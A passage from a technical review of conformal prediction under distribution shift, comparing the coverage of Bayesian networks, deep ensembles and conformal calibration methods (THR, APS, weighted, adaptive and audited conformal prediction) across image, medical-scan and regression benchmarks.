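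The four scorers share one model's weights, so they probably share many of its errors. At a 95% target on a medical evidence dataset, the ensemble removed only 16.8% of sentences, while a single hand-written prompt removed 30.5%. Adding a more detailed task description to the ensemble's prompts reversed this result. The ensemble needs four model calls, and in serial tests it took 2 to 18 times as long as one call.

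The ensemble's advantage over its best single scorer was smaller with a stronger model. On four datasets, it was 0.036 to 0.090 in mean average precision with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 0.018 to 0.040 with GPT-5.6-terra.

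## What conformal calibration does to coverage on shifted data

Under distribution shift, the conformal coverage guarantee no longer holds. A Bayesian neural network or a deep ensemble can return credible sets without a conformal step. These have no guarantee either, but they grow if the model becomes less certain on unfamiliar inputs, so their coverage might drop less than that of conformal sets.

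### One rule, two thresholds

A 95% credible set includes labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches 0.95. An APS set can use the same rule with the conformal threshold in place of 0.95.

Suppose a model gives an image's five labels the probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02. The 95% credible set keeps the first four labels, because the first three total only 0.93 and the first four total 0.98. The APS set keeps only the first two labels with a conformal threshold of 0.80, and all five with a threshold of 0.99.

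Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction*, call a model underconfident if its credible sets cover more than the target on the calibration data, and overconfident if they cover less. Suppose a model's 95% credible sets cover 99% of the calibration images. A threshold below 0.95 is then enough to cover 95% of them, so conformal calibration lowers it. Lowering the threshold can only remove labels, so each conformal set lies inside the credible set for the same input. This holds for shifted inputs too, so the conformal sets cannot cover more than the credible sets on any data. For an overconfident model, calibration raises the threshold above 0.95, so the conformal sets contain the credible sets and cover at least as much on any data.

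Scemama and Kapusta argue from average set size that if calibration shrinks the sets on the calibration data, it will probably shrink them on future data too, and smaller sets are less likely to contain the true label. With APS and a shared rule for the last label, the sets are nested, so shrinkage on the calibration data always carries over to future data.

Because the prediction sets are nested, we know whether calibration raises or lowers coverage, but not by how much. For an underconfident model, calibration drops the true labels that fall between the conformal threshold and 0.95. In the example, these are about 4% of the true labels on familiar data, where coverage falls from 99% to 95%. On shifted data, true labels tend to rank lower, so calibration can drop many more of them.

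The argument does not carry over to the THR score, which uses only each label's own probability. If the cut-off keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.04, an image with probabilities 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045 gets two labels in its credible set and three in its THR set. An image with probabilities 0.90, 0.03, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02 gets three labels in its credible set and one in its THR set. In general, neither set contains the other, so THR calibration can raise or lower coverage on new data.

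A THR set does lie inside the 95% credible set when the cut-off is above 0.05, because the labels outside the credible set have a total probability of at most 0.05. A high cut-off also limits the size of THR sets on unfamiliar images. At a cut-off of 0.25, a THR set can have at most four labels, while a credible set can have many more.

### Corrupted images

Scemama and Kapusta trained a small convolutional network, modelled on the 2012 network AlexNet, on CIFAR-10 in five ways:

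- ordinary training of a single network
- a deep ensemble of five such networks
- mean-field variational inference, averaging 30 draws of the weights
- stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler that adds momentum and friction to the noisy training steps, averaging 900 saved copies of the weights
- a last-layer Laplace approximation around a single trained network.

The calibration set had 1,000 test images, and the test set had the other 9,000. The tests also included altered copies of those 9,000 images, with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and fog, at five strengths each. The table describes the calibration images at a 95% coverage target.

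| Method | Credible set coverage | Credible set size | THR set size | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88% | 1.38 | 2.12 | 2.19 |
| Deep ensemble | 95% | 1.76 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Mean-field | 99% | 2.97 | 1.85 | 2.37 |
| Sampling-based | 99% | 2.82 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| Laplace | 99% | 4.96 | 2.06 | 2.66 |

The single network was overconfident, the ensemble was on target and the three Bayesian methods were underconfident, so calibration enlarged the single network's sets and shrank those of the Bayesian methods. The Laplace credible sets contained about half of the ten labels even on ordinary images. Whether a model is overconfident can depend on the target coverage. The ensemble was overconfident at a 99% target, where its credible sets contained the true label only 97% of the time.

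Calibration changed coverage on corrupted images much more than the set sizes suggest. For the sampling-based network, THR calibration removed about one label per set on ordinary images and lowered coverage on corrupted ones by about 20 percentage points. For the mean-field network, coverage fell by about 10 points. These two networks were the least accurate of the five on corrupted images, yet their credible sets had higher coverage than those of the single network and the ensemble. APS usually behaved like THR, but in some cases THR gave smaller sets on corrupted images and lost more coverage.

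### Medical scans

In the other experiment, a ResNet-18 sorted computed tomography scans of the body into 11 organ classes. Scemama and Kapusta trained on 13,000 front-on views and calibrated on 500 more. They tested on the remaining front-on views and on 8,829 side-on views of the same organs. They left out the Laplace approximation. On the front-on views, every conformal method had coverage between 94.6% and 95.8%, consistent with the guarantee. The next table gives coverage and average set size on the side-on views, again at a 95% target.

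| Method | Credible sets | THR sets | APS sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 68.4%, 2.15 | 69.7%, 2.24 | 77.6%, 3.57 |
| Deep ensemble | 76.5%, 2.57 | 64.9%, 1.59 | 80.1%, 3.23 |
| Mean-field | 92.2%, 4.79 | 66.5%, 1.50 | 84.2%, 3.26 |
| Sampling-based | 86.3%, 3.13 | 64.7%, 1.37 | 80.1%, 2.59 |

No method reached 95% coverage on side-on views. APS calibration raised the single network's coverage there by about nine points, although it added only a third of a label per set on front-on views. For the sampling-based network, THR calibration removed 0.7 labels per set on front-on views and lowered coverage on side-on views by almost 22 points, while APS calibration lowered it by only six.

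THR did so badly because its sets hardly grew. From front-on to side-on views, the sampling-based network's average credible set grew from 1.87 to 3.13 labels, but its average THR set grew only from 1.13 to 1.37. The network was less certain on side-on views, but few extra labels passed THR's fixed cut-off on each label's probability.

One result goes against the nesting argument. The ensemble's credible sets covered about 97% of the front-on views, so it was underconfident, and APS calibration should have lowered its coverage on the side-on views. Coverage rose instead, from 76.5% to 80.1%.

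The likely reason is that a credible set always includes the label that takes the total probability past 95%, while the standard APS score randomly leaves that label out of some sets. As an invented example, suppose a model gives every familiar image 0.99 on one label and 0.01 on another, and the top label is right 96% of the time. The credible sets contain one label and cover 96%, so the model counts as underconfident. APS randomly leaves the top label out of a few sets, so it needs a threshold of about 0.98 to reach 95% coverage. On a shifted image with probabilities 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the credible set still has one label, but the APS set includes the second label about two thirds of the time.

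The ensemble's results fit this explanation. On front-on views, its APS sets averaged 1.56 labels and its credible sets averaged 1.41. Randomized APS sets with a threshold of 0.95 or less lie inside the credible sets, so the larger APS average means the threshold was above 0.95 in at least some runs.

Always including the last label also makes some well-calibrated models look underconfident. If a model's probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10 are exactly right, the 95% credible set has to include both labels and covers 100%. This rounding up may therefore explain some of the Bayesian methods' 99% coverage. Real underconfidence probably contributes too. Kapoor and colleagues reported in 2022 that Bayesian neural networks tend to be underconfident in classification because they overstate aleatoric uncertainty.

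### Better without the conformal step?

Scemama and Kapusta conclude that a Bayesian network with no conformal step is generally the better choice when the priority is capturing the true label on unfamiliar inputs. They name one exception, side-on scans at a 99% target, where the APS sets of the single network (95.9%) and the ensemble (95.1%) had slightly higher coverage than the sampling-based network's credible sets (94.0%). But those APS sets contained about eight of the 11 labels, compared with 4.8 for the credible sets.

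Their advice is right about the experiments, but it mixes the question of whether to calibrate with the question of how large a set to accept. The sampling-based network's "95%" credible sets covered 98.9% of the familiar scans, so comparing them with conformal sets built for 95% coverage is unfair. Their results at the 99% target allow a fairer comparison for the same network.

| Set and target | Coverage, front-on | Size, front-on | Coverage, side-on | Size, side-on |
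|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible, 95% | 98.9% | 1.87 | 86.3% | 3.13 |
| THR, 95% | 94.9% | 1.13 | 64.7% | 1.37 |
| APS, 95% | 95.0% | 1.56 | 80.1% | 2.59 |
| THR, 99% | 98.9% | 1.91 | 86.8% | 3.15 |
| APS, 99% | 99.2% | 2.61 | 92.1% | 4.39 |

The 95% credible sets and the 99% THR sets are practically the same in all four columns. Raising the conformal target to 99% therefore gave this network about the same results as skipping the conformal step, and the conformal sets keep their coverage guarantee on familiar data. The match is looser for the mean-field network, whose 95% credible sets covered 92.2% of side-on views with an average of 4.79 labels, while its 99% THR sets covered 89.9% with 4.21.

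A 99% target needs more calibration data. With 500 scans, the threshold is the fifth largest score, so it depends on a handful of unusual scans. At that target, the average size of the ensemble's THR sets on side-on views varied by more than two labels between runs.

Whether Bayesian networks do better under shift is a separate question, and it calls for sets of equal size. The mean-field network's credible sets covered 24 points more of the side-on views than the single network's, but they were also more than twice as large. Among the sets in the scan table with between 3.1 and 3.6 labels, coverage was:

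- 77.6% for the single network with APS (3.57 labels)
- 80.1% for the ensemble with APS (3.23)
- 84.2% for the mean-field network with APS (3.26)
- 86.3% for the sampling-based network's credible sets (3.13).

Most of the 24-point gap disappears, but the Bayesian networks still cover roughly seven to nine points more than the single network and four to six more than the ensemble. The single network had the largest sets of the four and the lowest coverage. With APS at the 99% target, the mean-field network reached 96.4% coverage, again more than the single network and the ensemble, and its sets were smaller.

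The lead over the ensemble is less certain than the lead over the single network, because the ensemble's APS coverage varied by about three points between runs. On the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the mean-field network's credible sets were smaller than the sampling-based network's but contained the true label more often, so set size does not fully explain the difference in coverage there either.

### How far the results carry

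The sampling-based results come from single training runs, because the runs took too much computation to repeat. On CIFAR-10 the run took about four hours, compared with under four minutes for each ordinary network. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak by current standards. They needed about two labels to reach the 95% target, which Dabah and Tirer's ResNet-34 would reach with its top label alone. Scemama and Kapusta did not compare against a temperature-scaled single network. They acknowledge that they tested only a few of the many Bayesian and conformal methods. They leave for later work measuring coverage by set size and finding checks a user could run in advance to see whether calibration will help.

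No direct replication with larger networks seems to have appeared, but several studies are relevant to parts of the result. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, measured the coverage of 95% credible sets under shift, without a conformal step. On MNIST, mean-field variational inference had the highest coverage under shift but produced larger sets, and their size closely tracked how far the digits had moved. On CIFAR-10, with 20-layer and 50-layer ResNets and images shifted sideways, the temperature-scaled single network and the deep ensemble both had at least 95% coverage at every shift. The temperature-scaled network had the largest sets of any method, and the ensemble had the smallest sets among the methods that maintained 95% coverage.

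That result suggests that a network doesn't have to be Bayesian to give cautious credible sets. With a high enough temperature, a single network's credible sets cover too much on familiar data and more on shifted data. An ensemble seems to reach the same coverage with fewer labels per set. Kompa and colleagues also note an earlier finding that mean-field networks are hard to train on larger datasets, where deep ensembles performed best under shift. The mean-field network's lead on scans may therefore not carry over to a task such as ImageNet.

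Calibration can also reduce coverage for models that are not Bayesian. The newer image networks that Hekler and colleagues found to be underconfident are single networks with ordinary training. If their credible sets cover too much, APS calibration will shrink those sets and lower their coverage under shift.

In studies of single networks, conformal methods that return smaller sets lose more coverage on shifted data. *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022) calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs at a 90% target and tested on ImageNet-Sketch, which has drawings of the same kinds of objects. Coverage fell to 64% with APS and to 38% with RAPS, the version of APS that penalises long sets. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, found the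 same trade-off across 17 large pretrained image models. APS kept its coverage best under shift but returned larger sets.

Stronger networks seem to lose less coverage under shift. According to *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023), a ResNet-50 with THR fell below its 90% coverage target on every type of image corruption, even at the mildest strength. Two Vision Transformers with RAPS stayed within a few points of the target on most corruptions at the three mildest of five strengths. Fillioux and colleagues also found that transformers lost less coverage than convolutional networks. Scemama and Kapusta's drops of 20 points or more are therefore probably larger than a strong modern network would show under mild shift.

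For regression, the closest later test is *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026), which used seven engineering datasets and a 95% coverage target. Under soft shift, the test data are skewed towards one end of a variable, such as the age of concrete, but still overlap with the training data. Under hard shift, they lie beyond the training range or come from new operating conditions. The table gives average coverage, and the average interval width under hard shift as a share of the outcome's range.

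| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 70% | 0.56 |
| Gaussian process, conformal | 96% | 94% | 75% | 0.67 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 81% | 81% | 48% | 0.25 |
| Boosted quantile trees, conformal | 96% | 91% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Mean-field network | 96% | 90% | 54% | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% | 0.31 |
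| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% | 0.41 |

Before calibration, the intervals from the Gaussian process and the quantile trees covered too few of the true values. The conformal step widened these intervals and raised coverage under both kinds of shift, as expected from the argument about overconfident models. The comparison is not an exact test of nesting, because a fifth of the conformal versions' training data was set aside for calibration.

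On some datasets, calibration moved coverage in the opposite direction from the average. For the Gaussian process under hard shift, calibration raised coverage from 48% to 72% on a dataset about heating buildings, where the test buildings had more glass than any in training. On a dataset about ship engines, with test speeds above the training range, it lowered coverage from 80% to 54%. If the Gaussian process was underconfident on the ship data, that would explain the drop.

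Lawal and colleagues did not apply conformal calibration to the neural networks. Without shift, the networks' intervals already covered about 96% of outcomes, so calibrating them to the 95% target would have changed them only slightly. Coverage still fell to between 54% and 65% under hard shift, which shows that a model needing almost no conformal correction on familiar data can miss more than a third of outcomes under shift.

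## Whether the scores stay informative under shift, and how coverage can be restored

The case for using ensembles and Bayesian networks on shifted data assumes that they become less certain as inputs become less familiar. If so, their scores would still rank likely answers ahead of unlikely ones after the conformal guarantee no longer holds. Coverage would then fall more slowly, and prediction sets would stay small once a correction restored coverage.

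### The early comparisons

Much of the reputation of ensembles under shift comes from a study by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained classifiers on images, text, advertising clicks and bacterial DNA, then tested them on distorted or unfamiliar data. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths, making 80 test sets per dataset. The table gives the calibration error on a typical distorted test set (the median of the 80) and on a bad one (the upper quartile).

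| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature-scaled network | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Mean-field | 0.064 | 0.187 | none | none |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling worked well on mild distortions. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 0.022, against 0.031 for the ensemble. But the temperature suits the data used to fit it, and the error grew quickly as the distortion became stronger. The ensemble was also the most accurate method, and five members gave most of the benefit. To check whether the ensemble did better only because it was bigger, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters per layer.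 Under medium and strong distortion, these did no better than the ordinary single networks.

The ranking was less clear on non-image data. On the advertising data, the ensemble's median calibration error (0.100) was no better than the single network's (0.097), although its Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, was better. On the DNA data, the test set included 60 bacterial classes that were absent from training. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% were correct even for the best method. Prediction sets can't contain the true class for inputs from these new classes, because the model can only predict classes it was trained on.

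Calibration error is an indirect guide to coverage. Kompa and colleagues measured the coverage of 95% credible sets using the image predictions from that study. The table gives coverage and average set size on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The corrupted columns average over all distortions and strengths.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 95.3%, 11.0 labels | 85.3%, 80.7 labels |
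| Temperature-scaled network | 96.1%, 15.5 | 88.3%, 105.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1%, 13.3 | 85.8%, 87.6 |
| Mean-field, last layer only | 93.3%, 10.6 | 77.7%, 66.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 97.0%, 13.1 | 92.3%, 105.4 |

Every method's prediction sets grew six- to eightfold on the corrupted images, so all the models reacted to the shift, but coverage still fell. The ensemble and the temperature-scaled network are the fairest pair to compare because their sets were the same size on corrupted images. The ensemble's coverage was four points higher, so its extra labels were better chosen. A set of 105 labels is of little use to a person, whatever its coverage. Each method also had only one training run on ImageNet.

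For regression, Kompa and colleagues found that ensembles had poor coverage even without a shift. They trained 40 ordinary networks on each of nine datasets and took the middle 95% of their predictions as the interval. These intervals covered between 39% and 92% of outcomes, probably because the spread of the predictions doesn't include the noise in the outcomes. Mean-field intervals covered between 91% and 98%.

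### When accurate Bayesian averaging fails

The Bayesian methods in these comparisons all approximate the posterior crudely. A study led by Pavel Izmailov approximated it more closely, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but still found surprisingly poor results on shifted data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) later tried to explain these results. Covariate shift means that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between an input and its answer stays the same.

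On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average of a 20-layer ResNet was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single ordinarily trained network. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for the single network. With a smaller convolutional network on MNIST digits, the accuracy of one of the Bayesian networks fell to chance under fog or added brightness, while an ensemble of ten stayed above 90%. The Bayesian networks did best on rotated, stretched or displaced digits.

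The explanation starts with pixels that never vary. The corners of an MNIST image are always black, so the corner pixels have the value zero in every training example. A neuron in the first layer computes

z = φ( Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ + b )

where φ is a simple non-linear function. A weight wᵢ that always multiplies a zero has no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore provide no information about it, and its posterior is identical to its prior. Each network drawn from the posterior has a random value there. Ordinary training gives that weight a value close to zero, because weight decay shrinks any weight the data don't need.

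The random weights affect predictions only when the border pixels are nonzero. Suppose the weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and fog raises 100 border pixels from 0 to 0.5. The input to each neuron then receives random noise with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1² × 0.5²) = 0.5. Averaging over many draws of the weights does not remove the effect, because the non-linear activation function φ responds differently to positive and negative noise. A deep ensemble avoids this problem because weight decay shrinks these weights toward zero in every member.

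Izmailov and colleagues show that the same thing happens along any direction in which the training inputs do not vary, such as a fixed linear relation between pixels. This fits their finding that noise was among the most damaging corruptions, since noise breaks such relations everywhere. They propose a prior that gives very little variance to weights along those directions, which made the Bayesian networks more robust. Sharpening the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped against some kinds of noise but hardly at all on average. Many approximations that need less computation avoid the problem, which may be why Bayesian methods had looked robust before.

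These experiments measure accuracy, which does not determine coverage. In Scemama and Kapusta's corrupted-image test, the least accurate networks had the credible sets with the highest coverage. But a network that loses 25 points of accuracy needs much larger sets to reach any given coverage.

### What an ensemble adds to a single network of equal accuracy

Ovadia and colleagues compared an ensemble with networks that were less accurate even on ordinary images. In 2022, *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, by Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, asked whether an ensemble has any advantage under shift over a single network of the same quality. They used 137 networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and built ensembles of four.

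A network's accuracy on shifted images is largely predictable from its accuracy on ordinary images. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other for many networks, the points lie close to a line. Ensembles lay on the same line as single networks, and when Abe and colleagues fitted separate lines to the two groups, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. Ensembles also had no advantage on shifted data in log loss, Brier score or a squared measure of calibration error once performance on ordinary data was equal. The same was true of ensembles that mixed architectures, Monte Carlo dropout and BatchEnsemble.

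They also tested whether disagreement between members signals a shift. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction p as U(p) = 1 − Σ pₖ², which is zero when one label has all the probability. For an ensemble with average p̄,

U(p̄) = average of U(pₘ) + variance between members.

For networks A and B from the earlier example, the average uncertainty is 0.105 and the variance is 0.405, which add up to the 0.510 uncertainty of their averaged prediction. Variance between members was higher on shifted images, but it was nearly the same for shifted and ordinary images with the same average uncertainty. The rise came from a larger share of images on which the individual networks were uncertain. A conformal score that uses disagreement to detect unfamiliar inputs would therefore gain little beyond what the members' own probabilities already provide.

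An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider ResNet had practically equal Brier scores, both on CIFAR-10 and on a newly collected version of its test set. They also tended to improve on a single ResNet-18 for the same images. Their image-by-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.77 on the new one.

This does not contradict the 2019 study's results for wider networks. Those networks had twice the filters and so roughly four times the weights, while the ensemble had ten times the weights, and the study did not match the two for accuracy on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a model, since training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy. They found that exact Bayesian inference, unlike ensembling, gives higher variance on shifted inputs at equal noise. Together with the results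 on pixelated images, this suggests that an accurate posterior can have higher variance on shifted inputs and still predict them badly.

The later proof about infinite ensembles by Dern and colleagues, which shares two authors with the study by Abe and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. The language-model results by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues are more favourable to ensembles, but they are about ranking contexts, not coverage after a shift.

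For choosing a model, the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues (2026) deserves more weight than the 2019 ranking because it measured coverage directly under mild and severe shift. Under severe shift, Monte Carlo dropout covered more outcomes than the ensemble, with narrower intervals. All the datasets were tabular, so image models may behave differently.

### Why a growing score is not enough

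Wider intervals on unfamiliar inputs do not guarantee the target coverage, because the conformal threshold is computed from the calibration data and does not change under shift. Coverage stays at 90% only if the 90th percentile of the true answers' scores also stays the same.

When the score is a normalised residual, coverage holds under shift only if the errors grow in proportion to the predicted spread. Suppose that on familiar patients both the predicted spread and the true standard deviation of the errors are 4 mmHg, so the 90% interval is ±6.6 mmHg. At a new hospital the model predicts a spread of 8 mmHg, and the interval widens to ±13.2 mmHg. If the errors have also doubled, coverage is still 90%. If they have tripled, coverage falls to 73%. A fixed interval of ±6.6 mmHg would then cover only 42%, so widening the interval helps a great deal but still leaves coverage far below 90%.

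For classification, the effect depends on the score. With a THR threshold of 0.8, a label needs a probability of at least 0.2 to enter the set. If a blurred image leaves the model so unsure that none of ten labels reaches 0.2, the set is empty. The model is right to be less confident, but the empty set lowers coverage, although a user could treat it as a warning. With APS, flatter probabilities bring more labels under the threshold, so the set grows. It can still lose the true label if that label falls further in the ranking than the set has grown.

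If the probabilities are exactly right for every input, the randomised APS score of the true label is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the input. Coverage is then 90% at each input, so a different mix of inputs cannot change it. THR's coverage can change with the mix even when the probabilities are exactly right. In the earlier example, THR covered 98% of easy inputs and 84% of hard ones, so its coverage falls from 91% to 85% if the share of hard inputs rises from half to nine tenths.

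A new threshold can restore coverage in all these cases, but it does not change how the score ranks answers. If wrong answers score as well as right ones after the shift, the corrected sets must include almost every possible answer, as they would if the score were pure noise.

### Weighting the calibration data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by letting calibration examples count more if they resemble the new data. The weight of an example is the density ratio

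w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the calibration data).

For a new input x, calibration example i has the normalised weight w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)). The remaining weight belongs to the new input and goes to an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90%.

In the earlier example, half the patients are predictable, with errors of standard deviation 2 mmHg, and half are noisy, with errors of standard deviation 6 mmHg. The plain residual score gives every patient an interval of ±7.7 mmHg. If nine tenths of the patients at a new hospital are noisy, that interval covers only 82% of them. The density ratio is 0.2 for predictable patients and 1.8 for noisy ones. Weighting the calibration scores by these ratios widens the interval to ±9.6 mmHg, which restores 90% coverage.

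The correction reduces the effective number of examples, because a few heavily weighted ones set the threshold. This number is commonly estimated as (Σw)² / Σw², which gives about 61 for 100 calibration patients with these weights. With only ten patients, five of each kind, a noisy new patient's own weight would be 15% of the total, and the interval would be infinite.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They made predictions with linear regression and created the shift by resampling with known probabilities. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighted intervals covered 90.8%, though coverage varied more across splits.

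That experiment used the true ratio. In practice, users have to estimate it from many unlabelled inputs from the new setting. The method also requires every new input to be possible under the calibration distribution. This requirement fails when the calibration scans are all front-on and the new ones are side-on, or when a ship's engine runs faster than any speed in the calibration data. The ratio does not exist in these cases, so weighting cannot be used under the severe shifts that reduce coverage the most.

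The weighted guarantee holds for any score, so it doesn't require an ensemble or Bayesian network. But a good spread can make the weights less necessary. In the patient example, intervals scaled by the true standard deviation cover 90% in each group, whatever the mix of groups. Better uncertainty estimates and density weights are therefore partial substitutes under covariate shift, though only the weights come with a guarantee.

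### When the frequencies of the answers change

Under label shift, the frequencies of the answers change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. In drug discovery, for example, the measured compounds are often the most active ones, while a chemist wants predictions for the whole library. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same strategy here as for covariate shift, but with the weight w(y), the ratio of an answer's new frequency to its old one.

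*Conformal Bayes under Label Shift* (2026) tests what a Bayesian score adds to these weights. The study uses simulated data, a Bayesian linear model on fixed features, and w(y) proportional to exp(βy), where a larger β favours larger answers more strongly. The value of β is known. All the weighted methods use the negative log of a predictive density as the score, with three different predictive densities:

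- the ordinary posterior predictive
- the posterior predictive multiplied by w(y), which adjusts the prediction after training
- the predictive from an adjusted posterior over the weights.

In the easy setting, with 5 features and 2,000 training examples, unweighted conformal Bayes fell to 83.9% coverage at β = 0.6, while all three weighted methods stayed at 90%. Adjusting the prediction gave the narrowest intervals, and the ordinary predictive gave the widest.

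With 50 features and only 50 training examples, unweighted coverage was 88.3% at β = 0.6 and weighted coverage was again 90%. Adjusting the prediction now produced intervals 11.5 wide, compared with 6.6 for adjusting the posterior. Multiplying a normal density by exp(βy) moves its mean by β times its variance. The true noise variance was 1, so the right shift was 0.6. But the model's variance averaged about 6.4 because it also included epistemic uncertainty about the weights, so the prediction moved by nearly 4.

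The ordinary posterior predictive with weighted calibration was almost as narrow as the better adjustment in this setting. Overall, weighted calibration restored coverage every time, while the Bayesian refinements helped in one setting and could do serious harm in the other. A neural network with millions of parameters is closer to the second setting. The method would also have to estimate β for such a network, and it has no closed formula for the adjusted posterior.

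### When the change is visible

Sometimes we know how each test case has shifted, for example when a sensor has failed or a patient lacks one of several scans. Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, points out that removing an input type breaks exchangeability with calibration data that had all of them. Using a separate threshold for each combination of available input types guarantees coverage within each combination. However, each combination needs its own labelled calibration examples, and four input types have 15 possible combinations.

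The model in that study is a single network that outputs an amount of evidence for each label from each input type. A missing input type contributes no evidence, so the uncertainty rises automatically. An ensemble could replace this network without affecting the guarantee, which comes from the thresholds. A better score would only make the prediction sets smaller.

### When labels arrive over time

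A demand forecast or a weather prediction soon meets the true answer. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use that feedback and need no knowledge of how the data are changing. Their method replaces the fixed error rate α with a working rate αₜ, which sets the threshold at step t. After each answer arrives, it updates

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one prediction in ten is a miss.

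Adding up the updates over T steps gives the guarantee:

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ at the end) / (γT)

The working rate cannot drift far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it drops below 0, the prediction set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the rate rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows. With these settings, the gap is below two percentage points after 10,000 predictions, for any sequence of data. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on two real datasets with large visible shifts and found its coverage robust.

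The guarantee applies only to the long-run average. If a sudden change raises the miss rate to 40%, the working rate falls by about 0.0015 per prediction, so moving it from 0.10 to 0.02 takes more than 50 predictions, many of them misses. A score that grows with the shift should shorten this period, because the threshold then needs to move less. An ensemble or Bayesian network could help by providing such a score, although the theorem holds for any black-box model. A larger γ also speeds up the adjustment but makes set sizes less stable.

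### When a few new labels are available

If a few hundred labeled cases from the new setting are available, the simplest way to restore coverage is to compute a new threshold on them. Those cases are exchangeable with future ones, so the ordinary guarantee applies again, with the old model and any score. The guarantee is for average coverage, which can still be too low for a group of inputs on which the old model fails.

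Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, address those inputs with a second model. They split the new labelled data in two. On one part they train an audit model to predict whether the old model's top label is correct for a given input. On the other part they compute the threshold. They combine the two models in one of two ways:

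- With two classes, the audit model's estimate replaces the old probabilities. If the old model gives "tumour" 0.99 but the audit model gives it a 55% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45.
- The threshold can instead depend on whether the audit estimate lies above or below cut-offs such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which guarantees coverage on each side of every cut-off.

Neither method assumes anything about the kind of shift. Both were tested on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. The old model was trained on images from one hospital, and a tenth of the new images came from another. Every method reached the 90% coverage target on average. The table shows average set sizes and coverage on the unreliable images, which the old model classified correctly only 14% of the time.

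| Method | Size, 500 labels | Coverage on unreliable images, 500 labels | Size, 2,000 labels | Coverage on unreliable images, 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, new threshold | 1.04 | 20% | 1.04 | 24% |
| Retrained model | 1.25 | 89% | 1.13 | 91% |
| Audit, replaced probabilities | 1.05 | 79% | 1.03 | 90% |
| Audit, several thresholds | 1.09 | 84% | 1.06 | 88% |

A new threshold alone left at least three quarters of the unreliable images uncovered, because the old model was often confident and wrong on them. The audit sharply raised their coverage with almost no increase in average set size. Retraining did as well on the unreliable images but produced larger sets overall.

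Prediction sets grew more on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the images had lost much of their contrast. With 2,000 labels, replacing the probabilities raised coverage on the unreliable images from 46% to 89%, but their sets contained more than eight of the ten classes on average. Average set size over all images rose from 1.9 to 3.5. The audit had found the images on which the old model failed, and that model provided little information about their labels. A model that remained more accurate under the corruption would have given smaller sets, and this is the clearest opportunity for an ensemble to help.

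The audit model can use many signals as inputs, including the old model's confidence, its entropy and the distance from the training data. Zhou and colleagues also list ensemble disagreement. On the image shifts that Abe and colleagues tested, disagreement added little once the members' own uncertainty was known, so it would probably improve the audit only slightly there. Zhou and colleagues name the quality of the audit model as the main limitation, because very small labelled samples must be used for both the audit and the threshold.
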